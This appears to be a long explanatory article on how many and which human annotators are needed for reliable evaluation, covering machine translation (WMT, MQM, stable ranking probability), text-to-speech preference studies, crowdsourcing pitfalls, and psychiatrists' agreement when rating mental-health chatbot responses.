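The evidence for using crowd workers dates from when translation systems were worse. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that this evidence may not apply to newer systems, whose errors are presumably harder to spot.

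Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-judge output from the 2020 competition. The study used ten sets of translations for each language pair. Humans had written three of the English–German sets and two of the Chinese–English sets. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, annotators mark each error in the text and label its category and severity instead of giving scores. A fixed set of weights then turns the errors into a penalty.

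| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A segment with one serious mistranslation and two awkward phrases gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, and lower scores are better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not derive it from how much such errors bother readers.

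Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each segment. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three. Each annotator judged all ten translations of a document. The researchers also collected ordinary ratings from 0 to 6 from both crowd workers and a separate panel of six professionals.

| Evaluation | Annotators, English–German | Annotators, Chinese–English | Ranks of human translations, English–German | Ranks of human translations, Chinese–English |
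|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 100 | 115 | 1, 4, 10 | 9 (of 9) |
| Crowd, 0–6 scale | 276 | 70 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 6 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Professionals, MQM | 6 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while the competition had ranked the Chinese–English human translation last. Not all of this difference is due to the choice of annotators. In the competition, the Chinese–English workers saw only English text and compared each translation with a reference. The English–German annotators were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers.

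The two sets of 0–6 ratings are a fairer comparison because only the annotators differed. For English–German, the crowd's averages ran from 4.85 to 5.31 and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16, so the crowd barely distinguished between translations that the professionals rated far apart. Hiring more crowd workers would have made the crowd's averages more precise but would not have helped them notice the errors.

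Six is still a small panel for claims about professional translators in general. The best evidence that six were enough here is that the two professional panels produced nearly the same rankings, even though they had no members in common and used different methods. The English–German rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring systems, and the Chinese–English ones only in a tie.

Freitag and colleagues also estimated how many MQM ratings a smaller study would need if each segment got just one. Reaching a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. With a fixed budget, judging three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than judging longer passages from fewer. These estimates come from simulations based on the six annotators' ratings, so they show how much data it takes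 to reproduce this panel's ranking, and another panel might rank the systems differently.

### Stable ranking probability

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of allocating the work, using a larger MQM dataset of nearly 140,000 segment ratings. Professional translators produced the ratings by judging systems and human references from the 2022 competition.

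| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Annotators | 7 | 6 |
| Annotators per document | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks of documents | 7 | 2 |

The English–Chinese data have a block design in which three annotators worked on half of the documents and the other three worked on the rest. In the English–German data, the groups of annotators overlap, and each annotator worked on three of the seven blocks.

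Three ratings of everything allowed Riley and colleagues to simulate many smaller studies by choosing whose rating to keep for each document. They could then change one feature of the design at a time and check whether studies with the same design agreed with each other. Their measure of this is the stable ranking probability (SRP):

**SRP(E) = (1/|π₂(E)|) × Σ SR(e₁, e₂), summed over all (e₁, e₂) in π₂(E)**

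**SR(e₁, e₂) = 1 if, for all systems i and j, SB_e₁(i, j) ⇒ B_e₂(i, j), and 0 otherwise**

E is a set of studies with the same design, and π₂(E) contains every ordered pair of them. SB_e₁(i, j) means system i is significantly better than system j in the first study. B_e₂(i, j) means i is ahead of j in the second study by any margin. A pair of studies therefore counts as stable only if every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, and otherwise counts as zero.

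Suppose one study finds A significantly better than B and C, with B slightly but not significantly ahead of C. A second study also ranks A first, but finds C significantly better than B. The pair is stable in that order, because the second study also ranks A above B and C. It is unstable in the reverse order, because the first study ranks B above C. The SRP of these two studies is therefore 0.5.

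Riley and colleagues chose such a strict measure because rank correlations mostly reflect the easy comparisons, which nearly every study gets right. But by this definition, a study that finds no significant differences agrees with every other study, so a design could score well because it has too little power to detect differences. The simulated studies also share the same six or seven annotators, so SRP shows whether a ranking stays the same when the work is divided differently among them. A new panel might change the ranking more.

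### One annotator for all the systems

WMT's direct assessment tasks show how allocation can go wrong. In the earlier tasks, annotators saw isolated segments, and nearly every task included all the systems. In 2019 WMT began showing whole documents so that annotators could judge sentences in context. A task of about 100 segments then had room for only a few documents, each translated by one system, so an annotator might never see most of the systems.

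Knowles (2021) shows in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* why this undermines z-scores. Suppose an annotator gives a translation 50 points. Its z-score is 0 if the other scores in the task are 25, 50 and 75, but 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. The z-score is supposed to correct for strict annotators, but here a translation gets a higher z-score because it appears alongside bad ones.

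To see how much this mattered, Knowles recalculated old WMT rankings without the scores for human translations. If z-scores corrected only for annotators' strictness, removing those scores would not change the order of the other systems. The order changed in 18 of the 25 rankings based on whole documents and in four of the 21 based on isolated segments. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places. But even the clear winner for Chinese–English in 2020 no longer ranked first alone when Knowles artificially lowered the human translations' scores. Documents also varied in difficulty, so two similar systems could get different scores because one was scored on harder texts.

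Giving every system's translation of a document to the same annotator solves both problems. Riley and colleagues call this "pseudo-side-by-side", because the annotator still judges one translation at a time. For English–German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random. They also gave each annotator equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents. This balances out an annotator's general strictness, but not their reaction to a particular text. Its stability usually fell between that of the other two designs.

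Z-scores greatly improved the stability of studies with random allocation or very uneven workloads, but usually helped only a little when each annotator judged all the systems and workloads were equal. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend them only weakly.

### When equal workloads help

Riley and colleagues simulated how much uneven workloads, which are common in crowdsourcing, affect the stability of system rankings. The simulated workloads ranged from equal shares to the most uneven split their data allowed, in which three people did all the English–German work or two did all the English–Chinese work. Rankings were most stable with equal shares for English–German, but with the most uneven split for English–Chinese.

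The way the annotators disagreed explains this. Riley and colleagues measured how similarly two annotators ranked the systems, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Ranking based on | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents both annotators judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English–Chinese annotators disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall. A made-up example with two annotators and two documents shows why this matters. Each number is system A's lead over system B.

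| | Xu, document 1 | Xu, document 2 | Yan, document 1 | Yan, document 2 | Average if one person judges both | Average if they take one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about documents | +3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | always +1 | +3 or −1 |
| They disagree about systems | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +3 or −1 | always +1 |

In the first row, both annotators favour A by one point overall, so the result is the same whichever of them rates all the documents. Splitting the documents between them makes the result depend on who rates which. In the second row, each annotator has a consistent preference, and splitting the documents balances the two preferences. The English–Chinese data were closer to the first row and the English–German data to the second.

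This doesn't mean that Chinese translations need fewer annotators, because the two datasets also differed in their systems, document lengths and blocks. Two English–Chinese annotators who worked together shared about 90 documents, while two English–German annotators shared at most about 50. Averaging over more documents tends to raise agreement by itself. Researchers also can't know in advance whether their annotators will agree overall. If they don't, giving one person most of the work will build that person's preferences into the ranking. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement about individual documents.

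Riley and colleagues also compared one rating per document with two ratings on half as many documents, at the same total cost. One rating on more documents was consistently more stable in both language pairs. This matches Steen and Markert's result for summaries, where nested designs beat crossed ones. Riley and colleagues caution that noisier annotators might change the result, since theirs were experts who knew the task well.

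### Stable and wrong

SRP compares studies only with each other, so a ranking can be perfectly stable and still wrong. A team that ranked translation systems by output length would get the same order every time. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method that makes rankings more stable might also move them away from the true order. Another 115 crowd workers with the same instructions might well have put the human Chinese–English translation last again, and a larger crowd would have done so more reliably.

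Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, rule out this kind of error by defining a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements. Human evaluation is then unbiased by definition, and a crowd that overlooks subtle mistranslations is right on average even if a translator would disagree. Within that framework, they show that random error alone can make human evaluation less accurate than an automatic metric. A metric is biased but has little random error, so it can be better at picking the winner when judgements are few or the systems are close. They describe a case at WMT in which annotators disagreed with most metrics about two systems, and a second round of human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

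### How many judgements a close comparison needs

In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons between pairs of systems that Microsoft had collected over two years, with about 600 direct assessment judgements per system. For each language pair, they found the score gap above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. Among the ten most-tested language pairs, this threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points out of 100. In nine of the ten, the median gap between systems was smaller than the threshold, so most of the money went on comparisons that found no significant difference.

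These thresholds are probably too optimistic. Wei and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the observed gap, which also largely determines whether a result is significant. If the true gap is just large enough to be significant, about half of all studies will observe a smaller gap and find no significant difference.

Thresholds of this size are expected with ratings this noisy. Crowd scores at the 2021 competition had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 600 independent judgements per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems' mean scores is 29 × √(2/600), or 1.7 points, so a gap has to reach about 3.3 points to be significant. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgements, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

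Wei and colleagues conclude that a notable increase in power would take at least two to three times as many judgements. Using automatic metrics to reduce the noise usually helped only as much as collecting about 1.2 times as many judgements, because much of the variation comes from annotators, and metrics can't predict that variation.

They suggest saving money by stopping some comparisons early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one would produce too many false positives, so their procedure fixes three checks in advance and uses a threshold of 0.0221 at each instead of 0.05. It also stops a comparison without finding a difference if the p-value at a check is above 0.5. In simulations, this procedure needed an average of 990 judgements per comparison to reach the same power as the usual 1,200. The savings come partly from accepting that some small differences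 will be missed.

All of these figures hold only if the judgements are independent of each other. If only a few annotators made them, the smallest detectable gap would be larger than stated.

### WMT today

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators judged the 2025 output. For most language pairs they used Error Span Annotation, a cross between MQM and direct assessment in which the annotator marks errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Each translation received two such annotations. English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese used full MQM. The 2026 task description (WMT, 2026) again includes human evaluation.

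Riley and colleagues' results suggest that, for ranking systems, annotating another document would have been more useful than annotating the same one twice. But WMT also uses these annotations to test automatic metrics, including on individual segments, and a second annotation is more useful for that.

Competition at the top has also become closer. Human translations reached the leading group in only six of 15 language pairs, whereas professionals ranked all of them first in the 2020 data. The organisers responded by choosing harder texts, which may widen the gaps between systems. Kocmi and colleagues found that automatic scores could not replace the annotators. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower.

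Showing annotators longer passages leaves room for fewer separate texts. The English test set had 62 speech documents but only 14 news documents and nine social media threads. Its literary part had 85 segments, all from the first two chapters of one amateur story. The literary results for English therefore depend on how well each system handles that story, however many professionals judge the segments.

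## Large crowds: how many raters steady a ranking, and what more raters cannot repair

Almost anyone can say which of two recordings in their own language sounds better, so a study of synthetic speech can recruit far more people than one that needs professional translators. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had 1,915 raters compare seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, using 5,357 sentences.

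Candidates first had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, and then justify their choices in a further test. Those who passed received training. In each comparison, a rater saw a sentence, heard two anonymous versions of it and chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". Raters scored particular qualities, such as expressiveness, only after locking in that answer. Each rater was supposed to judge 150 randomly drawn sentences, but the total of about 120,000 comparisons averages only 63 per person.

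A Bradley–Terry model turned the preferences into one score per system. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the scores s of two systems predict how often one beats the other:

**P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))**

Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first with 1,129 points and ElevenLabs v3 had 1,056, so listeners should prefer Gemini about 60% of the time. Sonic 3 was five points behind ElevenLabs and shared second place with it. With a gap that small, listeners should prefer ElevenLabs about 51% of the time. IndicF5 came last with 806.

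Most scores had a margin of error of two to four points. Anand and colleagues calculated these margins by resampling the preference data 500 times. If they resampled individual comparisons, as their description suggests, they treated each person's 60 or so comparisons as independent, and the margins are too small. Resampling whole raters would have avoided this.

### What a rank correlation of 0.95 means

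To find out how many raters a stable ranking needs, Anand and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with fewer raters and compared it with the full one. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

**ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))**

n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The target was 0.95. The ranking of seven systems reached it with about 100 raters, but the ranking of five systems needed about 200.

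The formula explains at least part of why fewer systems need more raters. If two neighbouring systems swap places, Σd² is 2, which gives a correlation of 0.96 with seven systems but 0.90 with five. A target of 0.95 therefore allows one such swap among seven systems but none among five. The choice of systems also matters, because two near-equals such as ElevenLabs and Sonic 3 will keep swapping places however many people listen.

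Anand and colleagues then fixed the number of raters at 200 and varied the number of sentences. With five or seven systems, it took about 1,000 sentences to reach 0.95, and with three it took about 500. More sentences made the scores more precise but barely changed the ranking.

These figures don't transfer easily to other studies. Each extra rater also adds comparisons, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more judgements. At 63 comparisons each, 200 raters make about 12,600, but 200 raters making five each might not produce a stable ranking. The raters were also spread over ten languages. An even split of 200 would leave 20 per language, too few to settle the order of the middle systems, which varied between languages.

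### One worker per comparison

A study that compares only two systems can stop collecting labels once one is clearly ahead. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) asked how many labels this takes and whether several workers should judge each pair of outputs.

They began with a simulation. Every worker has a capability c between 0.8 and 1, and every pair has a value d that shows how clearly system A's output is better. The worker picks A with probability (1 + c × d)/2. If c is 0.9 and d is 0.25, for example, the worker picks A 61% of the time. After n pairs, the evaluation stops if one system's share of the wins exceeds

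**0.5 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))**

where δ is the accepted risk of a wrong decision. With δ at 0.001, a system needs 61% of the wins after 300 pairs, or 56% after 1,000. Strictly, this guarantee covers one check at a sample size fixed in advance, so checking after every label makes the true risk higher than δ.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge which of two generated sentences was more natural. Ten workers judged each of 500 pairs, and the researchers drew smaller samples from their answers. They ran the harder of their two comparisons on two separate days. The table shows the average number of labels needed to reach a decision when δ is 0.001.

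| Who judges each pair | Simulation, average d = 0.25 | Simulation, average d = 0.125 | Mechanical Turk, first run | Mechanical Turk, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random worker | 338 | 1,440 | 356 | 281 |
| The same worker every time | 344 | 1,454 | – | – |
| Two workers, and a third if they disagree | 461 | 2,011 | 519 | 430 |
| Majority of five | 722 | 3,141 | 671 | 668 |
| Majority of seven | 866 | 3,647 | 823 | 954 |

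One random worker per pair always needed the fewest labels. A majority of seven is more dependable than one person, so it reached a decision in the first simulation after about 124 pairs instead of 338, but each pair needed seven labels. The figure of 356 is too low, because in a fifth of the samples behind it the 500 pairs ran out before one worker per pair produced a decision.

In the simulation, using a single worker for every judgement did almost as well as picking a random worker each time. The simulated workers vary slightly in skill, but they all lean towards the better system. In the variance formula, a is therefore zero, and there is nothing for additional people to average out. The result would not hold in the newspaper's study, because its annotators have preferences of their own.

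Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues also assume that workers are competent and try to answer well. If half of them clicked at random, the better system's expected lead would halve, as it does between the two simulation columns. More labels would solve this problem, but a decision would take about four times as many.

### Errors that a crowd shares

Crowdsourcing became popular in language research partly because averaging removes individual mistakes. Snow and colleagues (2008) showed that non-experts' combined judgements could match experts' in quality on a range of language tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) credit this finding with driving widespread adoption. Gillick and Liu (2010) were less encouraging about summaries in *Non-expert evaluation of summarization systems is risky*.

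Averaging reduces only the mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose program A's summaries are more accurate, so careful readers would prefer them by 0.2 points on average. The newspaper's crowd skims, and its members all give B an extra 0.5 points for its smoother sentences. The crowd then prefers B by 0.3 points. *a* doesn't include this shared preference, because it measures only how much annotators differ from each other.

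In the table, each annotator judges a different article, and the variances are the same as before (a = 0.25, b = 1.0, e = 1.5).

| Annotators | Standard error | Chance that A comes first, no shared preference | Chance that A comes first, shared preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 65% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 89% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

A larger crowd is more likely to find the better program if the raters do not have the shared preference, but more likely to choose the wrong one, with a small standard error, if they do. A mixed-effects model would not help, because nothing in these ratings distinguishes a preference everyone shares from a real difference in quality.

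The example is made up, but crowds seem to have this kind of bias. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge generated text by its form rather than its content. The Indian speech study could have a shared bias too. Only 114 of its 1,915 raters were aged 40 to 65, the oldest group. If older listeners have different tastes, the ranking would still stabilise after 200 raters, because both the small samples and the full leaderboard come from the same mostly young pool.

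### Crowd workers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested crowd ratings on a comparison with a fairly predictable result. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a human-written story, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write another story for each prompt. GPT-2's stories often went off topic, so the human stories should have scored higher on everything except perhaps grammar.

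Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Every run used new workers, who could rate as many stories as they liked. Most rated only one or two, while a very few rated more than half of the stories. The researchers also recruited three English teachers, who rated all 200 human-written stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories.

| Ratings | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
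|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side, human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side, GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
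| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The results differed across the three days, even though the stories and instructions were the same. If all 600 ratings from each day were independent, the difference between two days' averages would have a standard error of about 0.06. Likability rose by 0.36 between the first day and the second, about six times that standard error, perhaps partly because a few busy workers heavily influenced the averages. GPT-2's stories would have scored clearly below the human stories in likability if compared with the second day's ratings of the human stories, but slightly above them if compared with the first day's.

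Many workers also could not have read the stories properly. One took a median of 13 seconds per story. When Karpinska and colleagues dropped everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. Applying this filter to the second day's ratings raised the coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, a larger change than the difference between any two days. Requiring workers to have a stronger record of approved work hardly reduced the share of hurried ratings.

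When workers saw both stories together, the human stories' lead in relevance grew from between 0.02 and 0.27 points, depending on the day, to 0.79. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see one incoherent story after another rate more generously. Every worker in the GPT-2 run saw only GPT-2 stories, so this would have raised all their scores, however many workers took part.

Even when they rated human and GPT-2 stories separately, the teachers scored the human stories 1.28 points higher on relevance. Expertise probably doesn't fully explain why they saw the difference. The same three teachers rated both sets, so their harshness didn't affect the comparison, whereas different workers rated the human and GPT-2 stories. The teachers had also read 200 human stories before they saw any by GPT-2. Three is a small panel, but three other teachers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork,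 also rated the human stories higher on coherence, relevance and likability.

The teachers said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories before they settled on a standard, and most of the workers never rated that many. This is a reason not to hire 300 annotators for one item each, even though that design had the smallest standard error in the newspaper's example. The variance formula assumes that a person's first judgement is as good as their fiftieth. Practice matters less when people compare two outputs directly, because each output gives them a reference point for judging the other.

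Expert ratings were not much more expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the group from Upwork.

### Twelve workers out of 200

Another response to poor crowd work is to test people before hiring them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers for a study of summaries. All of them already had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more.

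| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Matched the researchers' own ratings with at most one mistake | 26 |
| Completed about an hour of further rating | 12 |
| Finished the main task within a week | 8 |

In the main task, workers judged how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The eight workers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the screening.

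The screened workers' high agreement did not show that their ratings were correct. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial or even negative. Zhang and colleagues accept that their procedure does not guarantee correct ratings.

A study that hires from this pool has at most 12 annotators, however many people it tested. With the newspaper's variances, 100 articles and three judgements per article, the standard error is 0.22 if eight annotators share the work equally, compared with 0.13 for 200 annotators. Screening probably also makes annotators more alike. If it cut a from 0.25 to 0.05, the standard error with eight annotators would fall to 0.15.

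But the result then describes only people who rate summaries much as the researchers do and will finish an hour of repetitive work. These may be the people a study needs for a task with clear right answers, but on a question of taste the test may remove legitimate disagreement. If the researchers are biased, selecting workers who match their ratings will give the whole pool the same bias.

A study could screen workers and still use many of them, but it would have to test far more candidates. At Zhang and colleagues' pass rate of 6%, finding 60 annotators would take about 1,000 candidates. At their cost of $42.80 per successful worker, the screening alone would come to about $2,570.

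### Raters who ask a language model

Many crowd workers can now get their answers from the same few language models, so they can also share those models' errors. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured language model use in a short survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They counted participants as suspected users if they repeatedly copied questions and pasted in answers, or if they admitted to using AI. Suspected users made up 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

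The method can miss users and wrongly flag others, and the survey asked for written opinions rather than ratings of system output. But suspected users also answered six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the other participants. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked carelessly. Careless clicking may well have played a part, since only 67.4% of suspected users passed a simple reading check that current models pass easily, compared with 90.9% of the others.

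Both explanations are bad for a study that relies on having many raters. If 40 of 100 raters copy the same model's preference, that preference has 40% of the weight in the average, and recruiting 1,000 people with the same habits would not reduce it. The study would be counting one model's opinion 40 times while claiming to report what people think, even though the copied ratings might be good. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', far above that of any group of crowd workers.

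The number of accounts may overstate the number of people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. None of the Prolific participants had closely related addresses.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, but the problem isn't limited to one platform. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, 58 of whom had done so to evaluate model output. Of the 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models in their data. The figure was 60% among the most experienced researchers, which suggests that others had missed some. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 further participants not to use AI and found no suspected cases. The original group of 50 had only four, so the difference could easily be chance.

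## Three clinical experts judging every response in a mental health safety test

Few crowd workers are qualified to judge how a chatbot should answer someone who hears voices or is thinking about suicide, so researchers usually recruit a few specialists and average their scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists agree enough for that average to be meaningful.

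The test used prompts written in the voice of users with depression, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three US-trained psychiatrists rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them.

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
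|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children and adolescents | Adults | Both |
| Clinical experience | 4 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Main concern, from interviews | Could this hurt someone? | Will the user go on to seek help? | Does it fit the user's culture and circumstances? |
| Mean of all ratings | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The psychiatrists scored every response on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two covered safety, measuring how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. The other six covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, the practicality of the suggested next steps, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and pointed to professional help. The rubric described each point on each scale. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked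 alone, and each gave an interview afterwards.

All three psychiatrists rated each of the 360 responses, so the design is fully crossed (N = 360, K = 3, J = 3). With three psychiatrists and three judgements per response, no other allocation was possible. Jafari and colleagues don't explain why they had all three rate everything, but the overlap let them measure agreement on every response.

### One psychiatrist's score and the average of three

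The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. For a single annotator's score, it is

**ICC(2,1) = v / (v + h + r)**

where v is the variance between responses in quality, h is the variance between annotators in harshness, and r is all the remaining variance. For the average of k annotators, the unwanted part shrinks:

**ICC(2,k) = v / (v + (h + r)/k)**

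The 2 stands for a statistical model that treats items and annotators as random samples. If v, h and r are equal, one annotator's score has an ICC of 0.33 and the average of three annotators' scores has an ICC of 0.60.

Harshness cancelled out when the newspaper's annotators compared two programs, but it counts as error here because each score is interpreted on its own. A 2 from a strict psychiatrist marks a response as poor even if a lenient colleague would have given it a 4. Another version of the measure, ICC(3,1), leaves out h and measures only whether annotators put the responses in a similar order. It would be 0.50 with equal variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both versions when they differ, because the gap shows systematic differences between annotators. Jafari and colleagues reported only the version that includes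 harshness.

The three experts' pooled ICC(2,1) was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance came from differences between responses. All eight factors fell below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in a common guideline, and boundaries had the lowest value at 0.087. The pooled figure is higher than the average of the eight factors (0.21), probably because pooling counts differences between factors as differences between items. For example, scores averaged 4.3 for severity of harm and 3.2 for boundaries.

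Jafari and colleagues describe the pooled estimate as stable because its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293. An interval that narrow almost certainly reflects only uncertainty about the responses, so three other psychiatrists could easily have produced a value outside it.

To see which topics caused the most disagreement, the researchers measured the mean deviation of the three scores, which is their average distance from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 have a mean deviation of 0.44, and 5, 4 and 3 have 0.67. Mean deviation was highest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566). It was lowest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461).

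The researchers emphasise the gap between suicide and ADHD, which was statistically significant (p = 0.022). But they had ten categories to choose from, and if they picked this pair after seeing the results, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries, where the mean deviation for GPT-5's responses was 0.92.

### How many psychiatrists would be enough

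The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single score:

**ρ_k = k × ρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ₁)**

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of a single annotator and ρ_k is the reliability of the average of k annotators. With the pooled value of 0.269 and three psychiatrists, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which is the ICC(2,k) that Jafari and colleagues reported. The same formula explains the gain from averaging crowd ratings of translations.

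Solving for k gives the number of annotators needed to reach a target reliability. For a reliability of 0.75, that number is 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up. The pooled value of ρ₁ gives 8.2, so the study would need nine psychiatrists.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
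| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

These numbers apply to scoring single responses. Comparing the four models would be easier, because each model's average covers 90 responses and the same psychiatrists rated them all. Steen and Markert's annotators agreed just as poorly on individual summaries but still ranked the systems reliably. Training a safety filter, however, requires a dependable label for each response.

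The formula is most useful before a study starts, when a small pilot can supply ρ₁. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used it this way to plan *PainterBench*, a benchmark in which AI models turn a given shape into an original drawing. Crowd workers rated each drawing's creativity from 1 to 5, and the researchers wanted the average ratings to reach a reliability of at least 0.75.

In a pilot with 30 drawings, the estimated single-rater reliability was 0.33, which would require seven ratings per drawing. Because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, the researchers used the lower confidence bound of 0.21 instead, which requires 12. They then collected 12 creativity ratings for each of 3,000 drawings. Each worker rated one batch of 30, so the study needed about 1,200 people.

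The cautious choice was necessary. The averages had a reliability of 0.80, which by the same formula means a single-rater reliability of 0.25, well below the pilot's estimate. Seven ratings would have reached only 0.70. The 0.80 is also slightly too high, because it leaves out differences in how harshly raters scored, which the plan had counted as error. The lower bound came from resampling the drawings, so it didn't account for the chance that the pilot's raters agreed unusually well.

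### An average that no psychiatrist would give

The Spearman–Brown formula treats each annotator's departures from the average as noise that cancels out as annotators are added. Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed because they followed different clinical principles. The formula can still be correct if each new psychiatrist is drawn at random from the same profession. The average judgement of many psychiatrists would then approach the profession's average opinion, but that opinion may be of little use.

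The experts' disagreement is clearest on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. In the interviews, C reported giving high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

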